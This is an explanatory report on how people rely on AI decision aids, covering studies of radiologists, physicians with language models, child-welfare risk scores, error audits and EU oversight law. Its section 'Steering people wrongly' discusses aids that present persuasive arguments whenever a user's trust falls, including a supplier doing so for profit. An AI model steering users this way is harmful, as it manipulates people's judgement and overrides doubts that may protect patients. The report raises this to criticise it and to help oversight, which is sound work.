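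### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

Interrupting everyone wastes the time of people who are already careful. *Adjust for Trust* tested giving extra support only when a user's trust was very low or very high. Each layperson answered 30 science questions and each doctor diagnosed 30 synthetic patients, with help from a simulated AI. For every case, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's answer and confidence, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

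The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their most recent trust rating was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when that rating was low and 40% otherwise.

If a participant's trust was below 5, the AI's next answer came with three or four sentences supporting it. If trust was above 8, the answer came with one or two reasons it might be wrong. The researchers tested each type of explanation separately against a version without explanations, in three settings: science questions with a well-calibrated AI, the same questions with an overconfident one, and diagnosis with a well-calibrated AI.

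| Trust before the case | Explanation added | Inappropriate reliance | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5 | Reasons for the AI's answer | 9% to 38% lower | 10% to 19% higher |
| Above 8 | Reasons against it | 19% to 36% lower | 8% to 20% higher |

The best figures in this table are the paper's headline results, up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy. They cover only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's and their trust was already very low or very high. "Inappropriate reliance" here is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate, so a 38% reduction does not mean 38% fewer mistakes.

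Timing seems to matter. Always showing reasons for the AI's answer did not bring similar gains and made the doctors less accurate. Always showing reasons against the answer helped less than showing them only when trust was high. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but an "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not reduce inappropriate reliance. In a further test with a real language model and 60 people, matched explanations raised accuracy from 58% to 68% when trust was very low or very high.

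These results need replication. Each version had only 20 to 30 participants, and a few people with persistently low trust could account for many of the low-trust cases. People who saw reasons for the AI's answer also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and the wait itself may have helped them.

The method would be difficult to use in ordinary work because it needs a new trust rating after every case. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from earlier interactions, such as the AI's recent accuracy. The estimates correlated with people's stated trust at only 0.25 to 0.51. None scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms. A system that relied on such estimates would often present arguments for its answer when it should have presented arguments against it.

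### Steering people wrongly

A trust rating doesn't measure whether trust is too high or too low, so the added arguments can do harm even when the rating is accurate. Suppose an aid contradicts a doctor in 100 yes/no cases and is right in 90 of them. She trusts it highly and accepts 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If reasons against its answers reduced these figures to 85% and 50%, she would reject three more wrong answers but also nine more right ones. *Adjust for Trust* acknowledges that high trust may be less of a problem when an AI is much more accurate than its user.

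The reasons given for an answer can also mislead. The researchers had a language model write reasons for every possible answer, so a doctor who distrusted the AI saw an argument for its diagnosis even when the diagnosis was wrong. That argument could weaken her doubt, which may have been the only thing protecting the patient from the error.

A supplier could also misuse the technique. If it earns money each time a doctor uses its aid, it has a reason to show her persuasive arguments whenever her trust falls, even if she has good reasons for doubt. The paper opposes using such methods to manipulate people and recommends telling users that the aid tracks their trust. A hospital should also be able to see when the aid adds an argument and whether the final decisions were right. The aid would be safer if it responded to the gap between a user's estimate of its accuracy and its actual record on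 that kind of case.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed evaluative AI, which offers evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask what supports that diagnosis, what counts against it, and how a blood clot in the lung compares. She then has to weigh the evidence herself and can't simply accept an answer. Fok and Weld think this might reduce the tendency to fix on one option too early, but they warn that making people think harder takes more time and effort.

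The experiments described above test this idea only indirectly. In one version, Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for both the AI's answer and the main alternative. In another, they added evidence for the alternative only when the AI's confidence was low. People who saw this second version agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but neither version significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone. The researchers suggest that the extra evidence may have made people suspicious without helping them find the right answer. Participants also found the two-sided explanations less useful.

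These results are evidence against simply adding the other side of the argument. They are weaker evidence against evaluative AI, because participants still saw a recommendation, which Miller would leave out. Without recommendations, however, Anna couldn't always follow the system, which would raise her score ten percentage points above her unaided score. The evidence alone would have to raise it by more than that to be the better option.

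Evaluative AI is more likely to help when people can easily compare the evidence for each option. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. They predict that showing people a route to one exit would not help much, but showing them the shortest route to each exit would. A hospital could test the idea on old cases by randomly giving some doctors a recommendation and others only the evidence for and against the two most likely diagnoses. It should compare both the doctors' accuracy and the time they take.

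### Decisions without a right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to trust calibration as a general goal. They imagine a hiker in fog who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. A decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. She was right to believe the aid about the distance, but perhaps she should have waited, turned back or called a more experienced hiker. A measure of her reliance would not show this.

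Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world decisions, where people can list the options and possible outcomes, from large-world decisions, where they can't. Calibrating trust requires a right answer to judge the advice against, and goals that stay the same while a person uses the aid. A large-world decision may have no right answer, and the aid may change what the person wants. Benk and Sokol would like AI to help people work out their goals and options, and choose a strategy for deciding, such as delegating to an aid, following a rule or taking small steps.

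The objection is convincing for such decisions as a whole, but less so for the claims within them. "The left path is shorter" and "these two drugs interact" are each either right or wrong. Someone deciding whether to have a risky operation needs to know how far she can trust the predicted survival rate, even though no accuracy record can settle how much risk she should accept. Benk and Sokol themselves consider trust calibration useful for well-defined problems. They also admit that it is hard to judge a decision by its process, since most people would not call the hiker's choice a success. They argue for their approach but don't test it in an experiment, so their paper can't show that it leads to better decisions.

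Fok and Weld object more narrowly to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose an AI predicts that two loan applicants who look identical on paper will both repay, but only one does. A lender who accepted both predictions appears to have relied on the AI well once and badly once, although he had the same reasons each time. They would instead judge his reliance by whether he could expect the AI to do better than he would, a test much like the rule given earlier for accepting advice.

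### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which fault a department has found among its users.

| Remedy | Fault it treats | Cost | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations that argue for the answer | Rejecting too much right advice | People also accept more wrong advice | Good evidence that they raise acceptance; little that they improve selection |
| Evidence that makes checking quick | Skipping checks that take too much effort | Hard to design, and impossible for some questions | Good for mazes, limited for real work |
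| Links to sources | Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot | Reading time, and many people never open them | One large experiment, with accurate sources |
| Pointing out contradictions | Missing errors in a fluent explanation | Misses consistent errors | Weak: three questions |
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Accepting advice without thinking | Time, annoyance and more rejected right advice | Moderate for reducing over-reliance, weak for improving decisions |
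| Explanations matched to trust | Trust that is too low or too high | Constant trust ratings, and a risk of steering people wrongly | Promising, but from small groups in one paper |
| Evidence for and against, without a recommendation | Fixing on the system's answer too early | More effort, and the loss of a possibly better answer | Weak: indirect tests only |

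## Testing and monitoring reliance in real work

Most of the experiments described so far used volunteers with no special knowledge of the task and little to lose from a bad decision. A radiologist knows more, has more at stake and is often short of time, so she might be better or worse than they were at choosing which advice to follow. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the tasks in recent studies with decisions people face in practice and argued that researchers largely neglect realistic decisions. The usual order of steps in these experiments is also artificial. Of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had people answer before they saw the advice, and only four showed the advice straight away, as many products do.

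Research suggests that professionals have many of the same difficulties as volunteers. It also shows that some workplaces give staff what they need to overrule a wrong answer.

### Radiologists and an AI that reads the same image

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

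The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its estimates narrowed the gap between the radiologists' assessments and its own by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

The average hid two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's estimate helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

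log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log odds from her own reading

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more often the AI produces a given estimate for patients with the disease than for patients without it. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to her own reading. The radiologists behaved as if *b* were 0.26 and *d* 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also made the double-counting error that Amin and colleagues describe in theory, treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own although both came from the same image.

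Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, a radiologist thinks this patient's chance is 10%, and a calibrated AI puts it at 50%. The AI's evidence has a strength of 4, meaning it multiplies the odds of disease by 4, and the fitted model predicts that she will raise her estimate to 17%. But perhaps she has already seen and dismissed the faint shadow that led to the AI's higher estimate. If only 8% of patients have the disease when her estimate is 10% and the AI's is 50%, she should have lowered hers slightly. Her reluctance to follow the AI makes her error smaller, since she would have reached 31% by giving its evidence full weight.

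Carelessness in an artificial task is unlikely to explain the results, because the radiologists were about as accurate as the doctors who had originally diagnosed these patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The researchers did not preregister their model of belief updating, so it is weaker evidence than the finding that AI estimates brought no average gain.

They also calculated who should decide each case if radiologists went on using the AI in this way. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lung, radiologists should take part in about half the cases even if a missed diagnosis is very harmful, and usually without seeing the AI's estimate. The AI should decide the rest alone. The calculation uses an algorithm from 2019 and does not account for how radiologists might change their behaviour if they knew why they had received a case.

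Firm suggestions can mislead specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made without suggestions.

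Some readers may never notice the evidence against a suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They looked at these cancers less often and for less time. According to a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities is unlikely to be enough, because the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did see them.

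An aid can still improve real screening even if people follow some of its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that came to light between screening rounds, some of which the readers had missed, was no worse (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial compared whole screening procedures, so it doesn't show how readers handled each wrong suggestion.

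### Doctors with language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the trial mentioned earlier in which GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The graders didn't know who had used the model.

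After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The model's score alone is not quite a fair comparison, because the researchers had carefully refined its instructions. The trial also does not show whether the physicians rejected good answers from the model or failed to get them, and a better interface could fix only the second problem.

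In a later, more encouraging trial, 92 doctors worked through five complex cases involving decisions about tests and treatment. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone, according to NEJM Clinician. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes the improvement as modest. It also notes that most randomised trials use written cases, whereas in a consultation the doctor is still gathering information when the AI makes its suggestions.

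None of these results shows what happens when the model is badly wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial to test this, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial. The 44 participants, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each assessed six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

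Physicians who received flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones, despite training and a free choice about whether to use the model. But every participant had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline without AI, while right advice greatly increased it.

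*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a way to reduce automation bias among 72 AI-trained physicians, using ChatGPT-5.1 and six cases, three of which had planted errors. One group saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

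The warning gave physicians a second source of information about each case, which general AI training can't do. But the trial doesn't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure, and half the cases contained errors the researchers had chosen. Other language models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes a model makes by itself, especially if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

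### Child-welfare staff with faulty scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

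A software fault then gave the tool wrong data about some families, often zeros instead of the recorded values. Most of the scores were only slightly wrong, but some cases received the mandatory label by mistake and others did not receive it when they should have. The researchers recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken labels, even though each override required a supervisor's approval. They did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Of the cases investigated, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared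 with 15% of the others.

This does not prove that staff recognised faulty scores. Someone who ignored the tool and judged each case from the call and the records would also investigate more of the high-risk families. But staff had not ignored the tool, since after its launch they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that staff never investigated.

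De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the workplace helped. Staff heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct data. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they had the authority to disagree with it. The study was retrospective and observational, so it can't show which of these mattered most. Access to the call and the records is the clearest difference from the X-ray experiment, in which the AI and the radiologist relied on much of the same evidence.

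### Designing a local test

A department that wants to know whether its staff can tell when to rely on the system needs to measure how the person alone, the system alone, and the two together perform on the same kind of case. Agarwal and colleagues used a method that suits a small department. Some of their radiologists read the same case with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart and in varying order, so differences in skill between radiologists did not distort the comparison.

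The test should use past cases with known outcomes, including many that the system got wrong. Suppose a hospital's decision aid is right 97% of the time, and the hospital tests staff on 200 past yes/no cases, 60 of which the aid got wrong. Staff correct 60% of the aid's errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its right answers.

| | Test set | Ordinary work, if staff behave the same way |
| --- | --- | --- |
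| Cases | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors by the aid | 60 | 30 |
| Errors that staff correct | 36 | 18 |
| Right answers that staff overrule | 7 | 49 |
| Accuracy of the aid alone | 70% | 97% |
| Accuracy of staff with the aid | 84.5% | 94% |

Staff improve on the aid by 14.5 points on the test set, but in ordinary work they would make its answers 3 points worse. The hospital should therefore report the two rates separately and apply them to the mix of cases it sees. Even then, the result may overstate how well staff do, because people probably check more carefully when three cases in ten contain an error than when three in a hundred do.

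The report should also give results by case type and by group of people affected. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool had not significantly widened or narrowed existing gaps in how staff treated Black and white children or families in poorer neighbourhoods, which an overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

Before anyone sees a result, the department should write down its main measure, the smallest difference worth acting on and its method of analysis. The main measure will usually be the number of wrong final decisions, weighted by the harm each kind does, with time per case as a second measure. Without a written plan, a manager can later choose a flattering measure, such as the over-reliance formula that gives the lowest figure. Qazi and colleagues dated their protocol 28 May 2025, about three weeks before their trial began.

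The plan also has to include the number of cases the test needs. Goh and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so their result does not rule out a smaller benefit that a hospital might still value.

### Rare errors and the size of an audit

Tests on old cases can't show what happens in routine work, so a department also needs to audit live decisions. If the system has a 3% error rate, a random sample of 200 cases will contain only about six of its errors, and chance could easily make that two or eleven. If staff caught three of the six, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, which is too wide a range to tell whether they miss most of the system's errors or only a few.

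Larger audits narrow the range slowly:

| Audited cases | Expected errors | Likely catch rate if staff caught half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 6 | 12% to 88% |
| 800 | 24 | 29% to 71% |
| 2,000 | 60 | 37% to 63% |
| 3,200 | 96 | 40% to 60% |

An expert who needs five minutes per case would spend 267 hours on the audit in the last row. An audit takes less time if it focuses on cases where errors are common. For the aid described earlier that was weak on unusual cases, a sample of 200 unusual cases would contain about 76 errors, compared with 20 in a random sample of the same size. The auditor should still include some routine cases, since people may be less alert to errors there, and should weight the results by how common each type of case is.

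The auditor must also choose cases regardless of whether staff accepted the aid's answer, because the most important errors to find are the ones that everybody accepted.

### Planted errors

A department can collect evidence faster by showing staff answers that it knows to be wrong. Suppose it handles 6,000 cases a month and plants one error in every 200. This gives it 30 known errors a month. There would also be about 180 real errors, but it could find them all only by checking every case. Two months of planting would give it 60 known errors, about as many as it would find by auditing 2,000 cases.

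Planting errors raises serious ethical objections. An error could reach a patient, and staff may resent being deceived. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised field trial of wrong scores in child welfare would not be ethically feasible, so an accidental fault gave them a rare opportunity to study the effects of such scores.

Planting old cases is safer. The department adds a past case to the day's list, along with the wrong answer the aid gave at the time. No patient is waiting for the result, so a missed error harms nobody. The aid's past errors are also more realistic than invented ones. However, staff spend time on a case that needs no decision, and they may recognise it.

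If a department alters answers in live cases, the software must keep the false answer out of the patient's record and show the right one before anyone can act on the false one. A crash before the right answer appears could cause harm, so departments should not use this method in emergency care. In either version, staff should agree to the programme in advance without knowing which cases are planted, and an ethics committee should approve it.

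Managers should not use the results to discipline individuals. Thirty planted errors a month shared among 20 doctors is one or two each, far too few to tell a careful doctor from a careless one. Planted errors should also be rare enough that they don't make the aid look much worse than it is. A rate of one in 200 raises the error rate that staff see from 3% to about 3.5%, while one in 20 would raise it to nearly 8% and could lead them to distrust a good system.

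### Watching for change

Reliance can change after a successful launch without anyone deciding to change it. The change will usually be visible in the decision log before people complain, but most of the signals have a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What to examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff accept more advice | They have learned that the aid is good | They have stopped judging its answers | How often they accept known errors |
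| Staff spend less time checking | They have become quicker with practice | They skip steps | Time spent on unusual cases, and whether they open the patient's records |
| Staff override more advice | The aid has become worse | They have lost trust for another reason | How often their overrides are right |

Suppose that when the aid contradicts them, staff accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones in the first month. Six months later, they accept 85% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Their acceptance of wrong answers has risen by 30 percentage points, compared with 15 for right answers, and their sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong advice has fallen from about 0.8 to 0.5. Measuring only the accepted right answers would make this look like progress.

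An alarm needs a threshold that the department sets in advance. If staff normally catch 60% of planted errors, they will catch 18 of 30 in an average month. They will catch 12 or fewer by chance in about one month in 50, so a count that low justifies an investigation, while a count of 15 does not.

When the aid is updated, the department should start a new record of results and not average them with the earlier ones. It should also rerun its stored cases, as described earlier, and replace the planted errors with ones that the new version makes.

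Performance can also change without a new version. In Allegheny County, the model stayed the same but the data reaching it became faulty. A weekly comparison of the scores staff saw with scores recalculated from the full records would have exposed much of the fault. Staff can notice when an aid contradicts the patient in front of them, but they cannot easily notice a gradual decline in its performance across thousands of patients. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that was already in use in hospitals when outside researchers found that its AUC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

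### Loss of skill

People who rely on an aid every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% after the aid became routine. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

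In a randomised trial of a similar aid, also described by Sánchez, adenoma detection rose from 40.4% to 54.8% while doctors used the aid. A clinic could therefore find more adenomas on most days, but fewer than it did before adopting the aid whenever the aid fails. The same loss of skill could make doctors worse at judging when to rely on the aid, because a doctor who can no longer recognise an adenoma herself can't tell when the aid has missed one.

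De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the hotline workers had learned to interpret the records before the tool arrived, and warn that people hired later might not develop that ability. A department should therefore compare new staff with experienced staff and consider training new staff without the tool first.

To detect a loss of skill, the department has to measure unaided performance before the launch and at intervals afterward. If unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, the department needs about 770 unaided cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. It could collect them by withholding the aid from a random 5% of cases, which would take less than three months at 6,000 cases a month. If the aid clearly prevents harm, withholding it from patients is hard to defend, and it is better to test staff on old cases without the aid.

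### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires suppliers to provide high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This applies in particular to systems that give recommendations for human decisions.

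According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as many in employment and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A hospital should ask its supplier which date applies to its decision aid.

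Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which staff must catch errors. Awareness alone may achieve little, since AI training did not protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial from flawed advice. A supplier can meet part of the requirement by putting a warning in the manual, but a hospital can find out whether its staff can act on that warning only by testing them with known errors.
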